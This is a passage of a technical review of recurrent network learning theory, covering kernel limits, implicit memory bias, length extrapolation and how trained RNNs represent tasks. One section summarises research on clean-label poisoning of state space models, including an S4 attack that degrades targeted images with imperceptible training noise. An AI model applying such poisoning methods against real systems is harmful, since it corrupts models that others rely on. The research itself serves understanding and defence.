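Simon and colleagues consider linearised networks useful but limited. They list kernel regression among the solvable cases of deep learning, alongside physics examples such as the harmonic oscillator. The architecture determines the kernel, so theorists can work out which functions a linearised network is biased towards. Given the structure of the data, they can also predict its average test error on any target. The theory reproduces double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as models grow, and some power laws relating test error to the amount of data.

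Simon and colleagues object that linearised networks often overestimate how much data learning takes, citing Vyas and colleagues, and that a linear problem removes the non-convex optimisation that makes deep learning hard to explain. Researchers disagree about what counts as feature learning, but Simon and colleagues say all agree that the hidden activities for a given input must at least change. These activities don't change in the NTK limit, so they call it "not the right one to study". They prefer the limits in which features change, and note that similar mean-field methods now apply to recurrent networks. They don't claim to have a replacement as complete as the kernel theory. The solvable models with real feature learning each capture one mechanism, and no common framework connects them yet.

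## Two opposite predictions about memory in linear recurrent networks, 2021 to 2025

Tests of the kernel view on images and text leave out memory, which is the main reason to use a recurrent network. Memory is easiest to study in a linear recurrent network:

$$h_t = W h_{t-1} + F x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t .$$

Here $F$ holds the input weights and $C$ the readout. With one input and one output per step, feed in a 1 followed by zeros. The outputs are $CF,\ CWF,\ CW^2F,\dots$, and this list is the network's impulse response. Its entry $L_j = CW^jF$ measures how strongly an input affects the output $j$ steps later, and $j$ is the lag. For any other sequence, the output is a weighted sum of past inputs:

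$$y_t = \sum_{j} L_j\, x_{t-j}.$$

Two linear networks with the same impulse response compute the same function, so the $L_j$ determine everything a linear network can remember. Learning is still a nonlinear problem, because $W$ appears $j$ times in $L_j$.

If every training sequence has length $k$, the loss depends only on $L_0,\dots,L_{k-1}$. A network with more than $k$ units can fit these perfectly and still do anything at longer lags. *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation* (Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which $W$ passes activity around a ring of $n$ units, so that every input returns to the output $n$ steps later. With 30 units, this network exactly matches a memoryless teacher (the network that produces the training targets) on training sequences of five steps. On sequences longer than 30 steps, it starts to repeat its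 input from 30 steps earlier, an error that more training sequences of length five would not reveal.

Length extrapolation therefore depends on which of the many perfect fits gradient descent finds. A 2021 theory predicts that it finds one with short memory, while a 2022 theory predicts that it recovers the teacher, however long the teacher's memory lasts.

### The kernel limit favours short lags

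Emami, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Bias of Linear RNNs*, computed the NTK of the linear network. They divide $W$ and $C$ by $\sqrt n$ and draw the entries of $W$, $F$ and $C$ from Gaussians with variances $\nu_W$, $\nu_F$ and $\nu_C$. As the width grows with the sequence length fixed, the kernel between the output at step $t$ of one sequence and step $s$ of another becomes

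$$K_{t,s}(x,x') = \sum_j \rho_j\, x_{t-j}\,x'_{s-j}, \qquad \rho_j = \nu_C\big(j\,\nu_F\,\nu_W^{\,j-1} + \nu_W^{\,j}\big) + \nu_F\,\nu_W^{\,j}.$$

The term with the factor $j$ comes from the gradient with respect to $W$, because $W$ appears $j$ times in $CW^jF$. The gradients with respect to $F$ and $C$ give $\nu_C\nu_W^j$ and $\nu_F\nu_W^j$, respectively.

With every variance equal to 1, $\rho_0 = 2$ and $\rho_1 = 3$, matching the two-step kernel that follows from the formula of Alemohammad and colleagues. At other variances, the two papers' results differ because they scale the weights differently.

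The kernel has no terms that pair different lags. A very wide linear network therefore trains exactly like a convolution with one free parameter per lag, $L_j = \sqrt{\rho_j}\,\theta_j$. Under gradient flow,

$$\frac{dL_j}{d\tau} = -\rho_j\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial L_j}.$$

If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the loss is half the squared error at the last step, the error at lag $j$ decays as $e^{-\rho_j\tau}$. Emami and colleagues set $\nu_W = 0.3$ in their experiments. The table adds $\nu_W = 0.9$ for comparison, with the other variances at 1.

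| Lag $j$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho_j$ at $\nu_W = 0.3$ | 2 | 1.6 | 0.78 | 0.045 | 0.0002 | about $10^{-50}$ |
| $\rho_j$ at $\nu_W = 0.9$ | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 0.003 |

At $\nu_W = 0.3$, lag 10 takes about 9,600 times as long to learn as lag 0. Emami and colleagues prove in general that after $\ell$ gradient steps of size $\eta$, the coefficient at lag $j$ has moved by at most a constant times $\rho_j\eta\ell$. The number of steps a network needs to learn a long delay therefore grows exponentially with the delay.

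The paper describes this as a bias towards short memory, but, as with the RNTK, how short depends on the initial scale. At $\nu_W = 0.9$ the network learns lag 10 faster than lag 0, and the weights peak around lag 8 before they decay. They must decay eventually, because a stable network needs $\nu_W < 1$. (The largest eigenvalue of $W/\sqrt n$ has size close to $\sqrt{\nu_W}$. The paper gives $\nu_W$, which leads to the same condition.)

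Training longer doesn't always remove the bias. When several solutions fit the data, a lazy network that starts with zero output converges to the one with the smallest $\sum_j L_j^2/\rho_j$. At $\nu_W = 0.3$, a coefficient at lag 10 adds about 9,600 times as much to this sum as one of the same size at lag 0.

Lags beyond the training length are not learned at all, because they never appear in the loss and the kernel doesn't connect them to lags that do. Suppose the teacher's response is $0.9^j$ and the training sequences have five steps. The true value of $L_5$ is 0.59, but the infinitely wide network keeps its random initial value, typically about 0.05 in size. It can therefore match the teacher for five lags and have almost no memory after that.

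### Where short memory helps and where it hurts

Emami and colleagues first tested the equivalence by training a linear recurrent network with $n = 1{,}000$ units and a convolution with weights $\rho_j$ on 50 noisy sequences of ten steps. The two training curves matched. The longest sequences in these experiments had 20 steps, below $\sqrt n \approx 32$, so they stayed within the range where Seleznova found the infinite-width description of a linear recurrence accurate.

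They then shifted the targets in time, so that the network had to reproduce a signal after a delay. The recurrent network's test error rose with the delay, and the weighted convolution's error rose with it. An ordinary convolution, which learns every lag at the same rate, did almost equally well at every delay. The task needed long memory, but this test used only ten training sequences.

The bias can help when data are scarce and recent inputs matter most. Emami and colleagues used a 51-minute recording of 52 neurons in a macaque's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. The monkey was moving a cursor to targets on a screen, and the models predicted its movement along two axes. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variance in new data that the predictions explain.

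| Training data | Axis | Linear recurrent network | Ordinary convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 minutes | horizontal | 0.604 | 0.586 |
| 4.5 minutes | vertical | 0.426 | 0.392 |
| 51 minutes | horizontal | 0.646 | 0.657 |
| 51 minutes | vertical | 0.591 | 0.603 |

With 4.5 minutes of data, the recurrent network did better, presumably because it barely used the longer lags and so fit less noise. With the whole recording, the convolution could estimate those lags and did better. The weighted convolution scored within 0.006 of the recurrent network in all four cases. The differences are only one to three points and come from a single recording, so they illustrate the trade-off but give little evidence of its usual size.

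### Recovering a teacher from its moments

Networks of finite width can behave differently. Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues studied a teacher with no memory, whose output is a multiple of the current input. They proved that if the student (the network in training) starts with a symmetric $W$ and $F = C^\top$, and training reaches zero loss, the student has no memory at any lag, so gradient descent avoids solutions like the ring. This doesn't require $W$ to shrink to zero. In their experiments, $W$ usually stayed far from zero, and the input and readout weights lined up with the directions that $W$ sends to zero.

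A memoryless teacher can't distinguish a preference for short memory from a preference for simple systems. Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets*, therefore gave the teacher $m$ hidden units and a memory that can last indefinitely. Their theorem assumes:

- The student has $n > k$ units, where $k$ is the training length, and $k > 2m$.
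- Both networks have a symmetric $W$ and are balanced, meaning $F = C^\top$. For the student this need only hold at the start.
- Training is gradient flow on unlimited data with uncorrelated inputs, so the loss is $\sum_{j<k}(L_j - \hat L_j)^2$, where $\hat L_j$ is the teacher's response.

If training reaches zero loss, the student then matches the teacher at every lag, however large $n$ is.

The first step of the proof is that balance survives training, because $F$ and $C$ play symmetric roles in the loss. The second step turns the impulse response into a question about probability. A symmetric $W$ can be made diagonal by a change of coordinates, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$. Balance then gives

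$$L_j = \sum_{i=1}^n F_i^2\,\lambda_i^{\,j}.$$

If the response is rescaled so that $L_0 = 1$, the nonnegative numbers $F_i^2$ add up to 1 and form a probability distribution. Let $Z$ be a random variable that equals $\lambda_i$ with probability $F_i^2$. Then $L_j$ is the average of $Z^j$, the $j$-th moment of $Z$. The teacher's corresponding variable $\hat Z$ takes at most $m$ values.

Zero loss means that $Z$ and $\hat Z$ have the same first $k-1$ moments. A 2011 theorem by Cohen and Yeredor states that if a variable takes at most $m$ values, any discrete variable with the same first $2m$ moments is identical to it. Since $k-1 \ge 2m$, $Z$ and $\hat Z$ are identical, and so are all their later moments.

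Suppose a one-unit teacher has response $0.9^j$ and the student is trained on sequences of three steps. The student must match $L_1 = 0.9$ and $L_2 = 0.81$, so $Z$ has mean 0.9 and second moment 0.81. Its variance is $0.81 - 0.9^2 = 0$, so $Z$ always equals 0.9. Every unit that contributes to the output therefore has eigenvalue 0.9, and the student's response is $0.9^j$ for every $j$.

This argument relies on balance. Without it, the weights $C_iF_i$ can be negative, so they no longer define a true variance, and even one slightly negative weight can turn a fading memory into a permanent one. For example, a student with eigenvalues 0, 0.5 and 1 and weights $-0.08$, 0.36 and 0.72 matches the teacher exactly at lags 0, 1 and 2. At lag 3 its response is 0.765 instead of 0.729, and at long lags it settles at 0.72, while the teacher's falls to zero.

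The condition on training length is also close to necessary. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues show that two different teachers with $m$ units can agree on their first $2m-1$ lags and differ at the next lag, so training a student on sequences of length $2m-1$ cannot determine which teacher produced the data.

Zero loss is an idealisation, and the paper's version of the result for small loss is much weaker. To keep the error below $\epsilon$ over the first $q$ lags, the proof requires a loss of order $\epsilon^{4m(q-1)}$. For a one-unit teacher ($m=1$), ten lags and an error of 0.1, this is $10^{-36}$, ignoring constants. No training run reaches a loss near that, so the evidence for practical networks has to come from experiments.

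### Small initial weights and longer sequences

Real networks don't start balanced, but they can get close if their initial weights are small. While the weights are tiny, $F$ and $C^\top$ each grow at a rate proportional to the other, so their difference shrinks exponentially while their sum grows at the same rate. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues prove that this happens with probability at least 0.75 for students with more than 20 units.

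In the experiments, a student with 40 units learned from a balanced teacher with five. The error at long lags was high for training lengths below ten and low above, as $k > 2m$ predicts, and students with 100 and 200 units showed the same pattern. The threshold also appeared when the theorem's assumptions did not hold. One teacher with ten units delayed its input, so its response was 1 at lag 9 and 0 at all other lags. An unbalanced student trained on 18 steps became inaccurate shortly after step 18, while one trained on 20 steps followed the teacher almost perfectly.

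The delay result matters because the theorem can't cover it. In a balanced network, $L_0$ is the squared length of $F$, so if the response starts at zero, $F$ must be zero and the network outputs nothing. The evidence for recovery is therefore experimental for pure delays, the task on which Emami and colleagues found short memory most harmful.

Gated networks showed a similar threshold, but at a different value. A 100-unit GRU learning from a 10-unit teacher GRU needed training sequences of about 40 steps, or four times the teacher's size. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues have no explanation for the factor of four. They had to train the teacher to imitate a chosen response, because a randomly initialised GRU either decays quickly to zero or explodes.

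### Why the theorems don't conflict

Cohen-Karlik and colleagues write that there is "no formal contradiction" with the earlier result. They attribute the difference to the data, saying that Emami and colleagues assume a stable teacher with a rapidly decaying response. The data doesn't seem to be the main reason, because the bound that Emami and colleagues prove holds for any fixed training set, and its decay comes from the student's initial weights.

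The more important difference is whether lags share parameters in a way that affects learning. Consider a single unit with $C = F = 1$ and $W = 0.9$. The inner product of the gradients of $L_i$ and $L_j$ is

$$2\cdot 0.9^{\,i+j} + ij\cdot 0.9^{\,i+j-2}.$$

The inner product is 4.55 for lag 2 with itself and 5.55 for lag 2 with lag 3. A small training step that raises the response at lag 2 by 0.010 therefore raises it at lag 3 by about 0.012, even if no training sequence is long enough to contain lag 3. In the infinitely wide network, the inner product for lag 2 with lag 3 is zero, because each of the $j$ copies of $W$ acts through a huge number of random paths, and the paths for different lags are unrelated.

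| | Emami and colleagues | Cohen-Karlik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Infinite, with sequence length fixed | Any finite width above the training length |
| Initial weights | Independent Gaussians of fixed variance | Balanced, which tiny random weights approach |
| Training data | Any fixed set | Unlimited, from a small balanced teacher |
| Effect of one lag on another | None | Strong, through shared eigenvalues |
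| Lags beyond the training length | Stay at their random initial values | Match the teacher's |

The first theorem depends on the kernel staying fixed, and the second on balance and a small teacher. Neither covers the cases in between, but one experiment by Cohen-Karlik and colleagues bears on them. When they increased the scale of the student's initial weights, the student needed longer training sequences to extrapolate well. Chizat and colleagues had found that a larger initial scale makes a model lazier, so this result would be expected if extrapolation depends on the rich regime. The link is only plausible, though, because the experiment didn't measure the kernel.

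The two accounts differ most on long memories. A network that sums all past inputs has a response of 1 at every lag, and a single unit with eigenvalue 1 can produce this response. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025) studies how training finds such solutions.

### Correct examples that break extrapolation

The recovery theorem assumes unlimited data. Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2024; NeurIPS 2025) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned* that when the training set is finite, adding a single example can prevent recovery, even if its label is correct. Security researchers call this clean-label poisoning.

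The model is a linear recurrence with diagonal $W$, as in many state space models. In the main theorem, the student's $F$ and $C$ are fixed at all ones and training changes only its $n$ eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, so its response at lag $j$ is $\sum_i \lambda_i^j$. The teacher has two units, with eigenvalues 1 and 0, and its response is $n$ at lag 0 and 1 at every later lag. The student can match this response by setting one eigenvalue to 1 and the rest to 0.

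Take training sequences of seven steps. The original training set has one sequence, a 1 followed by six zeros. Its label depends only on lag 6, so the student must satisfy $\sum_i\lambda_i^6 = 1$. The extra sequence has its only 1 in the second-to-last position, which requires $\sum_i\lambda_i = 1$. The ideal solution satisfies both equations, but gradient flow on both examples follows

$$\frac{d\lambda_i}{d\tau} = \Big(1-\sum_l\lambda_l\Big) + 6\Big(1-\sum_l\lambda_l^6\Big)\lambda_i^5 .$$

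Without the extra example, only the second term is present. The eigenvalues start near zero and at first grow extremely slowly, but the one with a slight lead speeds up long before the others. It reaches 1 while the rest remain near 0. Through this process, called greedy low-rank learning, the student learns the teacher's simple structure.

The extra example adds the first term, which pushes all eigenvalues up at the same rate. With eight units, they rise together to about 1/8 before the second term has much effect. By then the largest eigenvalue's lead is negligible relative to its size, and several eigenvalues can end up large. For instance, two eigenvalues of about 0.89 and six of about $-0.13$ fit both examples perfectly. A student with these eigenvalues has a response of 1.69 at lag 2 instead of 1, and by lag 50 its response has almost vanished, while the teacher's is still 1.

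Slutzky and colleagues prove that, from some set of near-zero starting points, training on the first example alone gives arbitrarily small errors, whereas adding the second keeps the error above a fixed floor. For eight units and seven steps, that floor is only about 0.001, but the measured increase in error was larger. Errors in the table are scaled so that a model that always outputs zero scores 1.

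| Setting | Without the special sequences | With them |
|---|---|---|
| As in the theorem | 0.0013 | 0.050 |
| Several sequences, with $F$ and $C$ trained | 0.19 | 16.6 |
| Followed by a nonlinear network | 0.0016 | 0.055 |

In the middle row, the poisoned student is far worse than one that outputs nothing. In the other two rows, it is about 30 to 40 times worse than before but still fairly accurate.

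They also attacked S4 on CIFAR-10. They added noise that people can't see to training images, concentrated it in the last elements of each sequence, and kept the correct labels. Adding 500 such images to 45,000 ordinary ones reduced accuracy on ten targeted test images from 70% to 10%, and adding 5,000 reduced it from 90% to 0%. These figures are for the targeted images only.

The theorem is consistent with the moment argument because two examples constrain only two combinations of lags, while the moment argument requires all of the first $2m$ lags to match. In this setting the student and teacher are both balanced, so seven linearly independent sequences would determine all seven lags, and zero loss would then make the student match the teacher. Poisoning of this kind requires training data that leave some lags undetermined.

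Slutzky and colleagues conclude that no fixed measure of complexity can explain when the networks in their theorem extrapolate. If gradient descent always chose the least complex solution that fits the data, by some fixed measure, adding an example that this solution already fits couldn't change the choice. A lazy network chooses this way, minimising $\sum_j L_j^2/\rho_j$, but the networks in the theorem don't. However, the proof covers a very specific case and possibly only a tiny set of starting points. The experiments are small and mostly start near zero, whereas modern state space models start from values designed to preserve memory.

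### The learning rate

Gradient flow has no learning rate, but the step size matters. In *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, Kamber and Parhi (2026) trained linear networks with 128 units to predict the next observation from a noisy system with four hidden variables. They used 16,384 sequences and training lengths of 4, 8 and 16. The data fixed the response at every lag in the training window, so all perfect fits agreed there. Kamber and Parhi prove that perfect fits exist with any eigenvalues for $W$, provided complex ones come in conjugate pairs, so the fits could differ without limit beyond the window.

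Kamber and Parhi started all runs from the same weights and tested them on sequences of 10,000 steps. The runs with the smallest learning rates, 0.016 and 0.017, stayed close to the Kalman predictor, the best possible for this system. At larger rates, training reached the edge of stability, where the sharpest curvature of the loss stays near $2/\eta$, the limit above which gradient descent with step size $\eta$ becomes unstable. Every run that reached the edge extrapolated badly. Among these runs, higher learning rates gave $W$ a larger leading eigenvalue, counting only directions that the input can excite and the output can detect. In the worst cases, the response grew exponentially after the training window.

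This goes against a common finding that large learning rates help generalisation, including length extrapolation in transformers. Kamber and Parhi suggest, but haven't proved, that flat solutions, the only ones at which large steps can settle, tend to have larger eigenvalues. Their networks started unbalanced and with weights of ordinary size, so the experiment doesn't test the moment theorem directly. But it shows that, even with plenty of data, a network can fit every lag it has seen and still fail on longer sequences because of the step size alone.

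## What trained recurrent networks represent, 2020 to 2026

A nonlinear recurrent network has no compact summary like a linear network's impulse response, so researchers train networks on small tasks and examine the weights and hidden states directly. Many of these experiments come from neuroscience, where recurrent networks serve as models of brain circuits. Most use networks of a few hundred units or fewer, far from the infinite-width limit.

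### Weight changes of low rank

Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, trained networks of 256 units on three tasks. In the flip-flop task, the network stores the sign of the last pulse on each of two input channels. In the context task, a cue indicates one of two noisy signals, and the network reports whether that signal is positive on average. In the comparison task, the network receives two pulses separated by a delay and reports which was larger.

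The recurrent matrix starts as a random matrix $W_0$ whose entries have variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, and training adds a change $\Delta W$. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one parts, each a column times a row, that can be ordered by size. Schuessler and colleagues kept only the largest parts of $\Delta W$ and tested the network again. When $W_0$ was zero, two parts were enough for the flip-flop task, four for the context task and six for the comparison task. With a random $W_0$, between 2 and 10 parts brought the loss below 5% of its initial value. The training method does not limit the rank of $\Delta W$, which has 65,536 entries.

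A linear network shows where the low rank comes from. It receives a constant input of 1 and must settle at the output $\hat y$. If $u$ and $v$ are fixed random input and readout vectors of length about 1, the settled output is $f = v^\top(I-W)^{-1}u$, and gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dW}{d\tau} = (\hat y - f)\,(I-W^\top)^{-1}v\;u^\top(I-W^\top)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is always one column times one row. Both change direction slightly during training, so the total change is not exactly rank one, but its second component stays very small.

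The random matrix $W_0$ speeds up learning because $(I-W_0)^{-1} = I + W_0 + W_0^2 + \dots$ amplifies both vectors. The squared length of each grows by a factor of $\beta = 1/(1-\sigma_w^2)$, and to first order the output rises $\beta^2$ times as fast. At $\sigma_w = 0.6$, learning takes about 41% as long as it does without $W_0$, and $\Delta W$ is about 64% as large. Networks also learned the three nonlinear tasks faster as $\sigma_w$ increased, until their activity became chaotic.

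Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of the initial weights $W_0$ after training but kept the learned change $\Delta W$ fixed. Performance collapsed unless $W_0$ was very weak, so $\Delta W$ depends on the specific $W_0$ used in training. This test does not distinguish lazy from rich learning, because a lazy network depends just as much on its initial random features.

The size of $\Delta W$ is more informative because it stayed constant as the width grew, whereas in the NTK limit it shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The output scaling helps explain the difference. The network divides its output by $\sqrt n$, and the readout entries start at about $1/\sqrt n$, so each unit's total weight in the output starts at about $1/n$. µP prescribes the same initial readout size.

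### Three ways to measure laziness

The usual measure is the relative weight change, $\|W_\tau - W_0\|/\|W_0\|$, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This ratio is misleading in Schuessler and colleagues' networks because the norm of $W_0$ grows with network size. It is $\sigma_w\sqrt n$, or 14.4 for 256 units at $\sigma_w = 0.9$ and 90 for 10,000 units. If training adds a rank-one matrix of norm 2 to both networks, the relative change is 14% in the smaller and 2% in the larger, so the larger network looks lazier.

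The effect on the dynamics can be the same in both networks. The eigenvalues of $W_0$ have magnitudes of at most about 0.9 at either width, so small activity dies out. A rank-one matrix of norm 2 can add an eigenvalue as large as 2. Activity along its eigenvector then grows until the nonlinearity stops it, so the network can hold a memory that it could not hold before. Weight change can also overstate how much the computation has changed, because renumbering the hidden units alters most entries of $W$ without altering anything the network computes.

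The other two measures compare matrices of similarities before and after training. The representation kernel contains the overlaps between hidden states,

$$R_{(x,t),(x',s)} = \tfrac1n\, h_t(x)\cdot h_s(x'),$$

and the empirical NTK contains the overlaps between output gradients. A common way to compare the kernels before and after training is the cosine of the angle between them, treating each matrix as one long vector:

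$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\langle K_0, K_\tau\rangle}{\|K_0\|\,\|K_\tau\|}.$$

A cosine similarity near 1 suggests lazy training, but it ignores overall growth in the kernel. In the two-weight model from the first section, the kernel is a single number, so the similarity is exactly 1 however much the kernel grows. A fair test measures the kernel's size as well as its direction.

The size of a network's initial readout weights affects how lazy the network is. According to *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* (2026), Schuessler and colleagues found that changing this size moves a network between using its recurrent weights as a fixed reservoir and restructuring them. This fits Chizat and colleagues' result that a larger output scale makes a model lazier.

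The rank of the initial recurrent matrix also affects whether learning is rich or lazy. Most theory starts from full-rank random matrices, but the connectivity of brain circuits may be closer to low rank. In *How Connectivity Structure Shapes Rich and Lazy Learning in Neural Circuits*, Liu, Baratin and colleagues (2024) found that high-rank starting matrices led to lazier learning and low-rank ones to richer learning, measured by how much the weights changed. This may be because a high-rank matrix spreads activity over many directions, which probably include some the readout can use. A low-rank matrix confines activity to a few directions, so training has to build the missing ones. If those few directions suit the task, a low-rank start could also be lazy.

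### The same destination from different starting points

A network may change a lot during training because it ends up with better features or because it started with worse ones. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, repeated Liu and colleagues' comparison and measured the hidden activity itself. They trained ReLU networks of 300 units on standard neuroscience tasks, such as deciding which way a noisy stimulus points, starting with recurrent weight matrices of different ranks.

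Their measure is manifold capacity. Take the cloud of hidden states that belongs to each category, and project all the clouds onto a random subspace. Then sort the categories into two groups at random and try to separate the groups with a flat boundary. The fewer dimensions this needs, the higher the capacity. It depends approximately on only two properties of the clouds,

$$\text{capacity} \approx \frac{1 + 1/\rho^2}{D},$$

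where $\rho$ is the typical radius of a cloud relative to its distance from the origin and $D$ is its effective number of dimensions.

Networks of every starting rank ended with about the same capacity. The low-rank networks changed more because they started with less. Chou and colleagues therefore describe low-rank networks as "poorer" at initialisation and richer in training, and high-rank networks as "wealthier" and lazier. Weight change alone would have made the low-rank networks seem to learn better features.

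Networks with equal capacity still differed in their representations. Those that started at low rank ended with clouds of larger radius and fewer dimensions than those that started at high rank. The formula allows this trade-off. Clouds with $\rho = 1$ and $D = 10$ have a capacity of 0.2, and so do clouds with $\rho = 1.29$ and $D = 8$.

Chou and colleagues also compared the measures on two-layer networks whose degree of laziness they set by hand. Capacity distinguished the settings better than weight change or the alignment of either kernel with the labels. They designed the capacity measure, so an independent comparison would be useful. Capacity also requires categories, so it does not apply directly to tasks with a continuous output, such as reproducing an angle.

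### The empirical NTK as a measuring instrument

One can compute the empirical NTK of a real network during training, rather than predict it from infinite-width theory, and use it to find out what gradient descent can change next. Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) did this for recurrent networks in *KPFlow* by splitting the kernel into two factors.

The split is easiest to see in the simple network without a bias. Let $g_t = W h_{t-1} + U x_t$ be the input to the units at step $t$. A small change in the weights alters $g_t$ directly, and also through the altered state it inherits from the step before:

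$$\delta g_t = J_t\,\delta g_{t-1} + \big(\delta W\,h_{t-1} + \delta U\,x_t\big), \qquad J_t = W\,\text{diag}\big(\phi'(g_{t-1})\big).$$

Stack the changes for all sequences and steps into one long vector. The propagator $\mathcal P$ turns the direct changes, in brackets, into total changes by carrying each of them forward through the matrices $J$. Its transpose $\mathcal P^\top$ carries errors backward, which is ordinary backpropagation through time. One gradient step of size $\eta$ then changes the states by

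$$\delta g = -\eta\,\mathcal P\,\mathcal K\,\mathcal P^\top e,$$

where $e$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the states. The parameter part $\mathcal K$ links step $t$ of one sequence to step $s$ of another with the strength

$$k = h_{t-1}\cdot h'_{s-1} + x_t\cdot x'_s .$$

Evaluating this at the output recovers the double sum from the derivation of the RNTK, where $\mathcal P$ contains the overlaps of backward signals and $\mathcal K$ contains the overlaps of hidden states and inputs. Here, however, both are computed from an actual network at its current weights.

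The factor $\mathcal K$ restricts learning because the table of strengths $k$ over all sequences and steps has rank at most the number of dimensions that the hidden states and inputs span together. If the hidden activity fills five dimensions and the input three, $\mathcal K$ can pass at most eight linearly independent patterns over time and sequences, however long the sequences are.

Hazelden and colleagues trained 500 networks, with initial scales $\sigma_w$ from 0 to 3, on a task called memory-pro, in which the network sees a point on a circle, waits, and then reproduces the point. The effective rank of $\mathcal K$ was low at every scale, only about 7 even at $\sigma_w = 3$, while that of $\mathcal P$ was high. Networks with a large scale started with chaotic, high-dimensional activity and trained faster. At $\sigma_w = 2.33$, the initial activity had about 40 directions that together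 captured 95% of it. After training, the networks typically had a ring of resting states that represented the circle, and the rank of $\mathcal K$ was similar at every initial scale.

A follow-up paper by Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), *The Global Empirical NTK*, shows how this restriction can stop learning altogether. For the simple network, the rate at which a small gradient step reduces the loss is

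$$\Big\|\sum_{x,t} a_t\,(h_{t-1},\,x_t)^\top\Big\|^2,$$

where $a_t$ is the backpropagated error at step $t$ of sequence $x$. A step at which both the hidden state and the input are near zero contributes nothing to the sum, however large its error. Hazelden and colleagues call this effect self-referential bias, because the network's current activity determines which errors can change it.

One test of the idea used two GRUs on the memory-pro task, where the network must respond while all inputs are zero. The first GRU had standard initial weights, and its hidden state decayed to zero during the response. Under stochastic gradient descent, it learned one of the three patterns that make up the target and then stopped improving. The second GRU's initial weights were chosen to give it five non-zero resting states, and it learned all three patterns. The first GRU could also solve the task when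 trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that rescales updates direction by direction. New hidden activity appeared after about 750 steps, shortly after the alignment between the kernel and the missing target pattern rose.

The starting kernel thus predicts quite well where plain gradient descent gets stuck, but it doesn't predict the escape, because the escape is a change in the kernel. The experiment used only one task and one specially built starting point, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training stalls for this reason.

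### Sudden changes in the dynamics

The kernel can also change abruptly. A bifurcation is a point at which a small change in the weights alters the kind of behaviour a network can have, for example by splitting one resting state into two. The simplest case has a single state variable $\alpha$ and one parameter $\mu$:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = (1+\mu)\,\alpha_t - \alpha_t^3 .$$

When $\mu$ is slightly below zero, $\alpha$ always returns to 0. When $\mu$ is slightly above zero, $\alpha$ has two stable resting states, $\sqrt\mu$ and $-\sqrt\mu$, so the system can store one bit.

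Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, asked what the empirical NTK of the hidden states does near such a point. The answer depends on the sensitivity $s_t = \partial\alpha_t/\partial\mu$. Differentiating the update rule gives $s_{t+1} = (1+\mu-3\alpha_t^2)\,s_t + \alpha_t$, and for a very small starting value $\alpha_0$ the solution is

$$s_t = t\,\alpha_0\,(1+\mu)^{t-1}.$$

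Away from the bifurcation the power shrinks $s_t$ quickly, but at $\mu = 0$ it has no such effect and every step adds to the effect of the parameter. The squared sensitivities over 25 steps sum to about $3\alpha_0^2$ at $\mu = -0.5$ and to $5{,}525\,\alpha_0^2$ at $\mu = 0$. The kernel contains these squares, so its entries for this direction grow nearly 1,900-fold as training moves $\mu$ from $-0.5$ to the bifurcation.

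In a network with many units, the amplified direction dominates and the kernel's effective rank falls to one. When a resting state becomes a cycle, the rank is two, because a cycle requires two dimensions. Hazelden and Shea-Brown proved a bound on the error of this low-rank approximation and checked it in 32-unit networks built to contain each of five standard bifurcations. The measured kernel approached the predicted rank, and the error fell sharply near the bifurcation.

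A kernel of rank one forces every part of a task through the same channel. Let $a_m$ be the overlap between the error on subtask $m$ and the amplified direction, and let $a$ be the sum of these overlaps. The loss on each subtask then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\mathcal L_m}{d\tau} \approx -c\,a_m\,a ,$$

with a positive constant $c$. If one subtask has an overlap of 3 and another of $-1$, then $a = 2$. The first loss falls at the rate $6c$, and the second rises at the rate $2c$.

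Hazelden and Shea-Brown observed this interference in a network that had to learn two resting states and a cycle at once. Around step 8,800, the loss on the resting states dropped suddenly, the loss on the cycle rose, and the effective rank of the kernel collapsed. The cycle took far longer to learn. The formula predicted the sign of most of these changes, but it was far off in a few cases where other directions also mattered. Rescaling the three most amplified directions at every update removed the jumps in the loss, but rescaling only one did not.

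They also computed the kernel in a network trained on 15 tasks while changing an input signal from its response-period value to its memory-period value. On the memory-pro task, the kernel peaked in the range where a separate analysis found resting states appearing and changing stability. However, the method can give false alarms, because the kernel can also peak when the dynamics slow down along one direction without a bifurcation. The theory also assumes that one bifurcation dominates at a time.

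A lazy network's kernel keeps its initial size and rank during training, so it can't explain a sudden drop in the loss caused by a new resting state.

### Counting ones in a string

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied a task for which one can identify the computation the network learns. In the streaming parity task, a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s is odd or even. A single changed symbol anywhere in the string reverses the answer.

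They trained a simple network of 100 ReLU units on all 2,046 strings of up to ten symbols, using stochastic gradient descent on the squared error, with small initial weights and no regularisation. The error also fell to zero on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. As with the linear networks that extrapolate to longer sequences, the training loss did not require this.

To find out how the network did it, van Rossem and Saxe converted it into a finite automaton, a machine with a limited set of states and a rule for moving between them after each symbol. They recorded the hidden state after every training string and treated two hidden states as one if they were within 1% of the typical spread of each other. The network responds identically to any later input when it starts from identical hidden states.

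Parity needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". The strings 011 and 101 can share a state because both contain two 1s, so their correct answers remain equal no matter what comes next. The strings 011 and 010 can't share a state because their answers already differ.

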